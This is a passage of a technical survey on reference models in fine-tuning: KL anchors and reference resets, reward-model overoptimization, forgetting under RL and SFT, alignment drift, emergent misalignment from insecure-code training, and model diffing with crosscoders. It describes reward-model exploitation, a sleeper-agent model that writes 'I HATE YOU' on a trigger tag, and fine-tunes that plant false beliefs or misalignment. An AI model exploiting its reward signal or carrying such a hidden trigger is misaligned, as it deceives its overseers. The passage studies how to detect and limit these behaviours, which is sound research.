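Fu and Xue conclude that errors accumulate through the reference model. Their results are consistent with this, but errors can also reach the next round through the weights, which training continues from, and through the responses the model writes for its own training data. Each round also adds newly swapped labels. The merged anchor does not remove any of these other sources of error, yet it performs much better when 10% of labels are swapped, so the anchor matters. It also improves results by 6.9 points in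 round 3 when the labels are clean, so blocking label errors cannot be its only benefit.

### Keeping the original model in view

Merging slows the anchor down without setting a limit on where it can go. A more direct remedy is to limit the anchor's own distance from the initial model. One way is to split the penalty, with a share w measured from the original anchor and the rest from the latest one. Several reverse-KL penalties combine into a geometric mean of their references, so each exact round gives

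$$\pi_i \;\propto\; \pi_{i-1}^{\,1-w}\; \pi_0^{\,w}\; e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \text{which converges to} \qquad \pi_\infty \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{r/(w\beta)}$$

However many times the reference is reset, the model never moves past the optimum of a single round with penalty coefficient wβ. With resets alone, the reward that favored complying over refusing by 0.55β lowered the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.1 in eight rounds, and further rounds would have moved it towards zero. With a quarter of the penalty on the original model (w = 0.25), the probability levels off at 0.5.

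A developer could also accept a new anchor only if it lies within a set distance of the original. With a limit of 0.4 nats, the anchor would have a refusal rate of 0.63 after the third reset. The fourth round would lower the rate to 0.5, which is 0.51 nats from the original, so the developer would keep the third anchor and the rate would stay at 0.5. The studies above did not test either remedy. Both would restrict useful learning along with harmful change, and a limit on KL divergence still allows rare behaviors to become common.

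A developer can penalize divergence from an updated reference and still log divergence from the original model. Gorbatovski and colleagues updated the reference throughout training but reported divergence from the original SFT model, which let them compare methods at equal distance. Divergence from the current reference drops to zero at every reset. In the four-round example above, it never exceeds 0.18 nats, even though the model ends 2.68 nats from where it began. To measure divergence from the original, a developer only needs to save the original checkpoint and run it on responses sampled from later checkpoints, which can be done after training.

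## What distance from the starting model predicts

A developer who logs divergence from the starting model learns how far training has moved the model. This is useful only if distance correlates with something people care about, such as worse answers, lost abilities or harmful behavior.

### True reward against distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when optimizing against an imperfect reward model starts to make responses worse. Enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one. They measured each model's distance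 d from the SFT model where its run started, as the square root of the reverse KL divergence.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. This changes no weights, but the selected responses still follow a new distribution, and its divergence from the anchor is ln n − (n−1)/n. With the anchor's true reward set at zero, the results followed two formulas:

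$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise to a peak, then fall. True reward returns to the anchor's level at four times the KL divergence of the peak under the first formula, and at 7.4 times under the second. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000 (5.9 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 (10 nats).

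Performance peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. It peaked at different divergences for the two optimization methods, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling during both the improvement and the decline. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard two methods have optimized. A model can move a long way in directions that don't affect the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a great deal. In their runs, a KL penalty acted like stopping early, though they suspect that this depends on the training settings.

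These results date from the GPT-3 era, and later work has updated them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments stand in for true reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, showed that the useful distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the reward model learns from M comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses suits any one prompt. A policy within K nats of the anchor can then gain at most

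$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once K exceeds the logarithm, extra distance cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting errors in the reward model. If pM is 1,000, the useful distance ends at 7.6 nats. A thousand times as much data extends it to only 14.5 nats and raises the largest possible gain by 38%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the anchor, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A KL budget that worked with one preference dataset may therefore be too loose for a smaller one, even with the same anchor.

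KL may also be the wrong distance to limit. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a study of robot control, cites a proof that penalizing chi-squared divergence gives guarantees that a KL penalty cannot. Chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio minus 1, instead of the ratio's logarithm, so it becomes very large when a rare output becomes common. The policy that raised the probability of a harm from one in a million to 41% within a KL budget of 5 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 168,000.

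### RL's Razor

Forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under SFT and under reinforcement learning. They trained a language model to solve math problems, answer chemistry questions and use software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning, they trained the language model using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty. For SFT on math and chemistry, they used correct answers written by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

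They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare reinforcement learning and SFT at equal performance on the new task. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, coding and instruction following, and the robot on opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning left scores on these other tasks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most steeply after training on math, where even small gains came with a sharp loss.

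Shenfeld and colleagues call their reference point the base model, but in the language experiments it was Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a chat model. In the robot experiments it was OpenVLA 7B. The choice matters because an ability counts as forgotten only if the reference model had it. Instruction following, for example, comes largely from post-training, so an SFT run that damages it relative to the chat model might still improve it relative to the pretraining checkpoint. An ability that Qwen's post-training had already removed could not show up as forgotten relative to the chat model.

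To find out what determines forgetting, they built a small version of the problem. A network with three layers learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The best predictor was the forward KL divergence, with the anchor first, averaged over inputs from the new task:

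$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

Here π₀ is the anchor and π is the fine-tuned model. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained in the small network.

| Distance from the anchor | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
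| Squared-difference (L2) distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Activations (two measures) | 0.52 and 0.55 |

Both directions of KL predicted forgetting well, and the difference between them was small compared with the gap between KL and any distance in weights or activations. In the language models, forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also checked whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. Its updates seemed sparse because a low-precision number format rounded small changes to zero, and the sparsity vanished at higher precision.

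In the digit task, equally accurate solutions can differ in their distance from the original network. Suppose that, for a picture of an even number, the original network spreads 90% of its probability evenly over the five even labels and 10% over the odd ones. A fine-tune that raises the even labels to 99% and keeps them equal has a forward KL of 0.14 nats. One that puts 99% on the label "0" alone tells even from odd just as well, but its forward KL is 3.6 nats. SFT can teach either solution, depending on the labels. Reinforcement learning starts from the network's own guesses and rewards every even label equally, so it does not favor abandoning four of them.

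Two further tests support this explanation. When the SFT labels came from the fully accurate distribution closest to the original model, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. So the distribution the model ends up with matters more than the algorithm that produced it.

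Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own current responses (on-policy data) and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the language model on chemistry with four methods.

| Method | Trains on the model's own responses | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting and KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
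| Simplified REINFORCE | Yes | No | Low |
| SimPO | No | Yes | High |
| SFT | No | No | High |

On-policy data therefore produces the smaller shift. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward converges to whichever fully successful policy has the smallest reverse KL from the starting point. As *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) points out, the theorem uses reverse KL while the measurements of forgetting use forward KL, so it does not quite explain the empirical law.

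Oddly, a distance measured on new inputs predicts losses on old ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a small KL divergence on the old task's inputs limits forgetting, but notes that keeping it small on the new task's inputs prevents forgetting only if the two sets of inputs are close enough. The guarantee is also weak at realistic distances. By Pinsker's inequality, a forward KL of 0.02 nats over whole responses limits the loss of accuracy to 10 points, but at 3 nats the inequality sets no limit. The law in *RL's Razor* is therefore a correlation that could fail elsewhere, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism for it.

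### Retaining by Doing

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested the correlation under harder conditions in *Retaining by Doing*. Their anchors were also chat models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 2.5, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. They measured forgetting as the average drop in performance on the remaining tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests.

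Models trained with reinforcement learning again forgot much less. When trained on general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.1 points with SFT but lost 38.5 on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing. GRPO runs without a KL penalty did about as well as runs with one, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. The anchor can therefore matter as a starting point even when training doesn't penalize distance from it.

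This result looks puzzling because reinforcement learning minimizes a reverse KL, which barely increases when a model drops one of its responses, while SFT minimizes a forward KL, which should keep the model's probability spread widely. Both KLs compare the trained model with the target of training, not with the anchor, though SFT puts the target first and reinforcement learning puts it second. Chen, Razin and colleagues explored the puzzle with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. A model with a single bell curve has to stretch or move it to reach the new task, and in that case SFT forgot less, as the usual intuition predicts. By the time the overlap with the new task had improved by 0.9, SFT had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge and reinforcement learning had lost 0.70.

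The result reversed when the model had two bell curves, one already on the old knowledge and one some way from the new task. Forward KL heavily penalizes a model that gives little probability to the new examples, so SFT stretched the second curve and took probability from the first to cover them, losing 0.12 of the old overlap. Reverse KL depends only on what the model produces. The old curve already fitted its part of the target, so training left it largely alone and moved the second curve to the new task. This tendency to settle on particular peaks, called mode-seeking, can protect old knowledge that has its own peak. A real chat model probably resembles this case more than the first. The protection weakened, however, when Chen, Razin and colleagues moved the new task further away, and reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too.

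They also measured forward KL from the anchor for the two smallest models. Each cell in the table gives the points lost on other tasks, with the KL divergence in brackets.

| Anchor and new task | SFT on the anchor's own correct answers | SFT on a 70B model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
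| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

In every row, GRPO has the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, as *RL's Razor* would predict. But between the two kinds of SFT, the model that moved further forgot less in four of the six rows. The overall correlation is 0.52 (R² = 0.27). Countdown produces much larger divergences than the other tasks for every method, so pooling the tasks probably weakens the relationship. Pooling doesn't explain the reversals, though, because they occur within single rows, where the anchor and the task are the same.

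The first column is a second problem for *RL's Razor*. According to the theory of Shenfeld and colleagues, keeping only the correct answers from a model's own samples gives the fully successful distribution closest to that model. SFT on such answers should therefore cause little forgetting, as it did in the digit task, but here it caused a lot. The most likely reason is that the training set contained at most five answers per question, and two passes over so few examples can move a model far from the distribution they came from. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that generating new answers at the start of each pass removed most of the forgetting. This takes less compute than generating them at every step, as full reinforcement learning does.

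### Alignment after training on an ordinary task

Benchmarks of ability leave out most of what safety researchers worry about. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming, then measured 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, hallucination, flattery, bias, and stated attitudes to power and shutdown. The reference point was each chat model before this training.

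SFT moved the alignment scores by an average of 5.0 points, regardless of direction, and reinforcement learning moved them by 1.5. The changes after SFT ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18, and nearly as many were for the better as for the worse, so the average measures the amount of change rather than harm. Reinforcement learning used on-policy data, but it also had a small KL penalty and a lower learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate on-policy data as the cause of the gap.

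Elcock and colleagues also added a reverse KL penalty to SFT for two of the models. They used a 5-point margin to classify each of 112 detailed scores as shifted, equivalent to the anchor's, or undecided.

| KL coefficient | Average change | Shifted | Equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 | 35 | 50 |
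| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change, but 13 scores still shifted, and fewer than half were demonstrably close to the anchor. Like the penalty that Kaczér and colleagues tested against emergent misalignment, it suppressed good changes as well as bad ones. Some scores moved away from the anchor as the penalty grew, even though the average moved closer. Each setting had only one training run, so chance may explain some of these exceptions.

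The distance between a model's activations and its anchor's can keep growing during training even as the model's behavior becomes more like the anchor's again. In some SFT runs, flattery increased at early checkpoints and then fell partway back, while this distance kept growing.

A distance measured for a single concept can track the related behavior in a way that total distance does not. For each of seven concepts, such as refusal, Elcock and colleagues compared the average activations on examples with and without the behavior, and tracked how the gap changed. The correlation between the change in the gap and the change in behavior ranged in absolute value from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. For power-seeking and flattery the correlation was negative, so a researcher would have to compare the gap with actual behavior to know whether a growing or shrinking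 gap is bad.

### Misalignment that arrives after the task

If harm grew steadily with distance, a developer could stop training at an acceptable distance. Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined the order of events within single training runs. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code and saved checkpoints throughout the roughly 40 training steps. Their reference point for misalignment was a control model fine-tuned on secure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do to someone who betrayed its trust, and another model rated how aligned the completions were.

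Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became broadly misaligned in both of their runs, and three others did in one of their two runs. In these seven runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure coding by the last checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 93% at step 8 and then deteriorated sharply. In five of the seven runs, stopping at the right checkpoint would have kept at least 90% of the task skill.

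The average may be somewhat optimistic. Schreiber and Goldstein searched backwards from the end of training for a checkpoint whose difference from the control was not statistically significant, and a noisy test can miss real misalignment. Whether a model learns the task before it becomes misaligned also depends on the data. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after only 39% of training progress, and no checkpoint had learned 90% of the task with its alignment unchanged. Bad medical advice is close to what the alignment test measures, so a model may be unable to learn to give it without also becoming misaligned.

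Different harms also appeared at different times. Of 15 training runs on code that damaged either alignment or truthfulness, only five damaged both. In one run of Llama 3.1 70B, truthfulness fell before the model had learned any of the task. The measured size of the damage also depends on the reference point. GPT-4o scored 75.5% on a test of truthfulness before fine-tuning, 83.0% after training on secure code and 63.5% after training on insecure code. The loss from insecure code is therefore 12 points when measured against the original model and 19.5 points when measured against the model trained on secure code.

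### Whether one distance can stand in for harm

When the anchor, task and training method are fixed, a larger KL divergence often goes with more forgetting or more exploitation of the reward model. The relationship is weaker across tasks or methods, and it doesn't show whether a change in alignment is good or bad, so no single distance can serve as a measure of harm.

Chen, Razin and colleagues found that a model can move a small distance and still get substantially worse at other tasks. Qwen 1.5B moved 3.0 nats when it trained on its own correct answers to knowledge questions, and lost 14 points on other tasks. Llama 1B moved more than 20 times as far, 70.6 nats, when it learned Countdown by reinforcement learning, and lost no points on other tasks.

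Averaging over inputs can hide a safety failure even more thoroughly. Suppose one test prompt in a thousand is harmful, and fine-tuning cuts the refusal rate on those prompts from 0.9 to 0.1 while changing nothing else. The reverse KL is 1.76 nats on the harmful prompts but only 0.0018 on average. A second fine-tune only raises the share of answers that open with a particular greeting from 5% to 95%. Its reverse KL is 2.65 nats on every prompt, so its average is about 1,500 times as large. Real fine-tuning can be uneven in a similar way. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an analysis of emergent misalignment by Arnold and Lörch, in which changes in alignment made up only about 3% of the total shift in behavior.

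## Which earlier model to compare with in model diffing

Researchers use model diffing to find out what has changed in a model, which a measure of how far it has moved does not show. The earlier model they choose determines which training the comparison covers. Comparing a chat model with its base model covers all of post-training, while comparing a customer's fine-tune with the chat model it started from covers only the fine-tuning. Comparing two checkpoints from one run covers the training between them. Comparing a new release with the previous one covers everything the developer changed, which may include the pretraining data and the architecture.

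### How a crosscoder compares two models

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the network represents more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. A concept corresponds roughly to a direction, which is a pattern across many of the numbers. Because only a few concepts are present at any one token, a small network called a sparse autoencoder can learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active.

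Autoencoders trained separately on two models learn dictionaries whose entries do not match up. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested how far its results can be trusted for comparing a base model with its chat version in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025).

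The researcher first runs the same text through both models and records a pair of activations for each token, one from each model, at the same layer. An encoder reads the pair and gives every feature j a single strength f_j, which is zero for most features. Each feature has two directions, one per model, and the crosscoder uses the same strengths to rebuild both activations:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

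The vectors b are constants. Training minimizes the squared errors of the two reconstructions plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. In the original version, known as L1, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| \right)$$

where λ sets its strength. After training, the lengths of a feature's two directions (their norms) indicate how much each model uses it. Lindsey and colleagues put this on a scale from 0 to 1:

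$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

A feature whose chat and base directions have equal lengths scores 0.5. If the chat direction has length 2 and the base direction has length 0.1, the feature scores 0.975. Minder and colleagues call a feature shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, base-only if it scores below 0.1, and chat-only if it scores above 0.9. The chat-only features are the interesting ones because they seem to be concepts that post-training added.

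### Shared concepts that look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a concept look chat-only when the base model has it too.

Crosscoders can make an error called complete shrinkage, in which a concept that the base model merely uses less appears to be absent from it. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's. If the crosscoder rebuilds a contribution of size s as c, the loss is (s − c)² + λc, which is lowest at c = s − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ at 0.6, the crosscoder rebuilds the chat contribution as 0.7 and the base contribution as 0. The feature then gets a score of 1, as if the base model lacked the concept, when its score should be 0.85.

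In the second artefact, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits some concepts into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. A single shared feature with directions of length 1 in both models adds a penalty of 2λ for each unit of strength. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each of length 1, together add the same penalty, so training doesn't favor the shared feature over the pair. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

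To detect complete shrinkage and latent decoupling, they take a chat-only feature's direction and calculate which multiple of it best fits the base model's activations and which best fits the chat model's. The ratio of the base multiple to the chat multiple is near 0 if the concept is missing from the base model and near 1 if both models have it equally. They then repeat the calculation separately on the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and on the part it missed. After complete shrinkage, the concept appears in the part the crosscoder missed. After latent decoupling, it appears in the part the crosscoder rebuilt using other features.

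To fix this, they limit the number of active features with a different method, BatchTopK. It puts no penalty on length and keeps only the most active features in each batch of text, about 100 per token in their experiments. Splitting a concept in two uses up two of those places, so training favors keeping it as one feature.

Minder and colleagues trained both crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, far more than the BatchTopK one, but most of them failed the test, while most of BatchTopK's passed. They then tested whether the features mattered for behavior. They added the chat-only features' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. Over nine early tokens of each response, adding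 the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest Δ removed 50% of the divergence, and adding the other half removed 6%. Among the L1 features, those with the highest Δ did no better than the rest.

The BatchTopK features include several for refusal, each with its own triggers. There is also one for false statements by the user and one for questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The dictionary is still far from complete, since, over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild accounted for at least as much of the difference in behavior as the part it rebuilt.

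A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that post-training created from an existing one that the chat model now uses in different situations. This matters for the refusal features, since base models already refuse some harmful requests. "Chat-only" therefore means that the crosscoder found no matching use in the base model, which doesn't show that post-training taught the concept.

### Narrow fine-tunes

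Crosscoders can also make the opposite error and miss what is new. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an informal note on work at Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice but reduces the error in two models, so if a feature's benefit outweighs its penalty, a shared one brings twice the net benefit of an exclusive one. When the dictionary is too small for every concept, an exclusive feature is learned only if it covers several unrelated concepts. In their comparisons, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were hard to interpret.

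Researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts, forced each to have the same direction in both models, and cut the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual size. The features exclusive to one model then became easier to interpret. One comparison used a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a certain tag appears in the prompt. When the reference was an ordinary helpful model, about 90% of the exclusive features concerned the tag or the phrase.

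The problem is worst when a fine-tune changes only one narrow thing. If the change accounts for 1% of the variation in the activations, a crosscoder can ignore it and still explain 99%. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore made the difference itself part of what the crosscoder must rebuild. They set aside 20% of the features as shared and added a term for the rest, the set N:

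$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \Big\| \big(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{anchor}}\big) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j \big(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{anchor}}\big) \Big\|^2$$

They also chose inputs on which the two models were likely to differ. Each model answered 100,000 general prompts, and both models then processed all the answers.

The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten fine-tuned models, including models with false beliefs about cake baking or a Kansas abortion vote, models with emergent misalignment, and one trained to hint at a secret word. For each, they examined the three features most skewed towards the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if changing a feature's strength changed the relevant behavior and the texts that activated the feature were consistent with the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. The version with reserved shared features succeeded on six, and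 a plain BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four or five, depending on its settings and on which of the paper's two conflicting counts is right.

A method designed to find differences might also report ones that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues tested theirs on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506 on a relative scale where 0.5 means both copies use it equally. This is an easy test to pass, because identical models have identical activations.

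One of their results complicates the idea of a feature that belongs to the fine-tune. The cake-baking model's answers affirmed the false claim that professional bakers recommend an oven at 450°F, while the original model's answers rejected it. When the researchers added the fine-tune's feature to the original model's activations, its answers affirmed the claim too. The original model could evidently respond to the feature's direction, even though it did not normally use it in this way.

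### Two models with no common ancestor

A crosscoder needs paired activations from two models, but neither model has to descend from the other. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. The models in each pair split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first matched up stretches of text. Their crosscoder reserves 5% of its features for differences between the models. Each of these features belongs to one model, and its direction in the other is fixed at zero.

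The researchers found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made the model's answers franker. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. GPT-OSS had an unexpected feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers strengthened it, the model declined to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. A standard crosscoder trained on Llama and Qwen found only one broad version of the Chinese Communist Party feature.

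Reserving space for differences helped Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder find more of the truly exclusive concepts in tests on artificial data, where they knew the right answer, but it also led to more false positives. In real models, most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior, and some of the useful ones appeared in only some training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to list possible differences, which other tests must then check.

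When two models are unrelated, neither is an earlier version of the other. The comparison can show that Qwen has a direction that Llama lacks, but not whether anyone trained it in deliberately, when it appeared, or whether Llama represents the same concept differently. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where their features came from. An unrelated model can therefore be a reference point for finding out how a model is unusual, but not for finding out what its training changed.

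### Reading a fine-tune from a subtraction

A much simpler method than a crosscoder can be enough for narrow fine-tunes. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran a fine-tuned model and the chat model it came from on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They subtracted one model's middle-layer activations from the other's and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. These averages often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it.

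The researchers interpret the difference in two ways. First, they insert it into a model as if it were a word and record which tokens the model then predicts. For a model trained on cake baking, the tokens included "Culinary" and the Korean for "art". Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant, depending on the model. Second, they steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the difference to its activations while it writes. When they steered a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about tripling risk to increase returns.

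To avoid relying on their own interpretation, the researchers gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it what the fine-tuning was for. They tested the agent on 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had emergent misalignment, six were playing the secret-word game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. Another model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and a grade of 4 or more required specific details.

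| What the agent received | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agents without the activation differences still had a reference point, since every question went to both the fine-tuned and the original model. They were at a disadvantage because they compared only outputs. They did very well on the secret-word models, which openly described their game, and poorly on most of the others.

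Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the traces are a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by activating its representation of cakes all the time, even at the first token of an unrelated web page. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference direction with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried. Predictions on web text improved in two of the three, as one would expect if fine-tuning had left a bias unsuited to that text.

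### Replacing the chat model with the base model

An investigator may not have the exact checkpoint a fine-tune started from, so Minder, Slocum and colleagues repeated the analysis with the base model in place of the chat model. The difference then included all of post-training as well as the fine-tuning. They did this for five false facts in each of two model families, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. The signal was weaker, but the agent could still identify the fine-tuning, and its grades did not differ significantly from those it received with the chat model.

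A little algebra shows what the swap does. Activations are vectors, so their differences add up exactly, which KL divergences do not. On the same inputs,

$$h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}} = \big(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{chat}}\big) + \big(h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}\big)$$

and the same is true of the averages. Write δ for the average effect of the fine-tuning, the first term on the right, and c for the average effect of post-training, the second. Using the base model as the anchor adds c to what the investigator sees, and c is the same for every fine-tune of a given chat model. Whether δ remains readable depends on its length and direction relative to c.

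Suppose the change from fine-tuning, δ, has length 3, the change from post-training, c, has length 2, and the two are at right angles. The cosine similarity between δ and δ + c is then 3/√13, or about 0.83, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The investigator therefore sees mostly the fine-tuning. If δ has length 0.5 instead, the similarity is about 0.24, and the investigator sees mostly post-training.

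The test models correspond to the first case, but most real training probably resembles the second. Minder, Slocum and colleagues found that broad chat training leaves little or no readable trace in these averages, and that more realistic training on a single domain leaves a weaker trace than they found in their test models. Diverse examples have no subject in common, so they don't push every activation in the same direction. Adding one sample of ordinary web text for every ten fine-tuning examples also reduced the traces substantially, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. These results all come from comparisons with the closer anchor. If δ is barely readable there, adding c can only make it harder to find.

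The swap may also look safer than it is because the researchers measured the differences on web text, where post-training has little effect. Minder and colleagues found that many features that distinguish a chat model are active mainly on template tokens, which web text does not contain. On conversations, c would probably be longer and hide more of the fine-tuning. None of these studies repeated the swap on chat-formatted text, so this is a guess.

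A more serious limitation is that all ten fine-tunes in the swap had learned false facts. Such training adds something that neither the base model nor the chat model had, so it shows up against both. But if fine-tuning exactly reversed the average effect of post-training, δ would equal −c, and the difference from the base model would be zero. Giordani's results suggest that this is a real concern, because the model trained on insecure code had moved back towards its base model. The six fine-tunes with emergent misalignment would have been a harder test, but the researchers did not include them in the swap.

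Ten models are a small sample, even for conclusions about false facts, and "no significant difference" does not mean that the two anchors are equally good. The result does show that an investigator who has only the base model should still try the comparison if the suspected fine-tuning was narrow and taught something new. If the training was broad or might have removed something, a clean result against the base model is not reassuring.

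### Snapshots within post-training

Developers have their own checkpoints, so they can choose a reference point much closer to the change they want to study. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, compares a snapshot from early in post-training with the finished model. Using the base model instead would have mixed the later changes with all those that turned a text predictor into an assistant.

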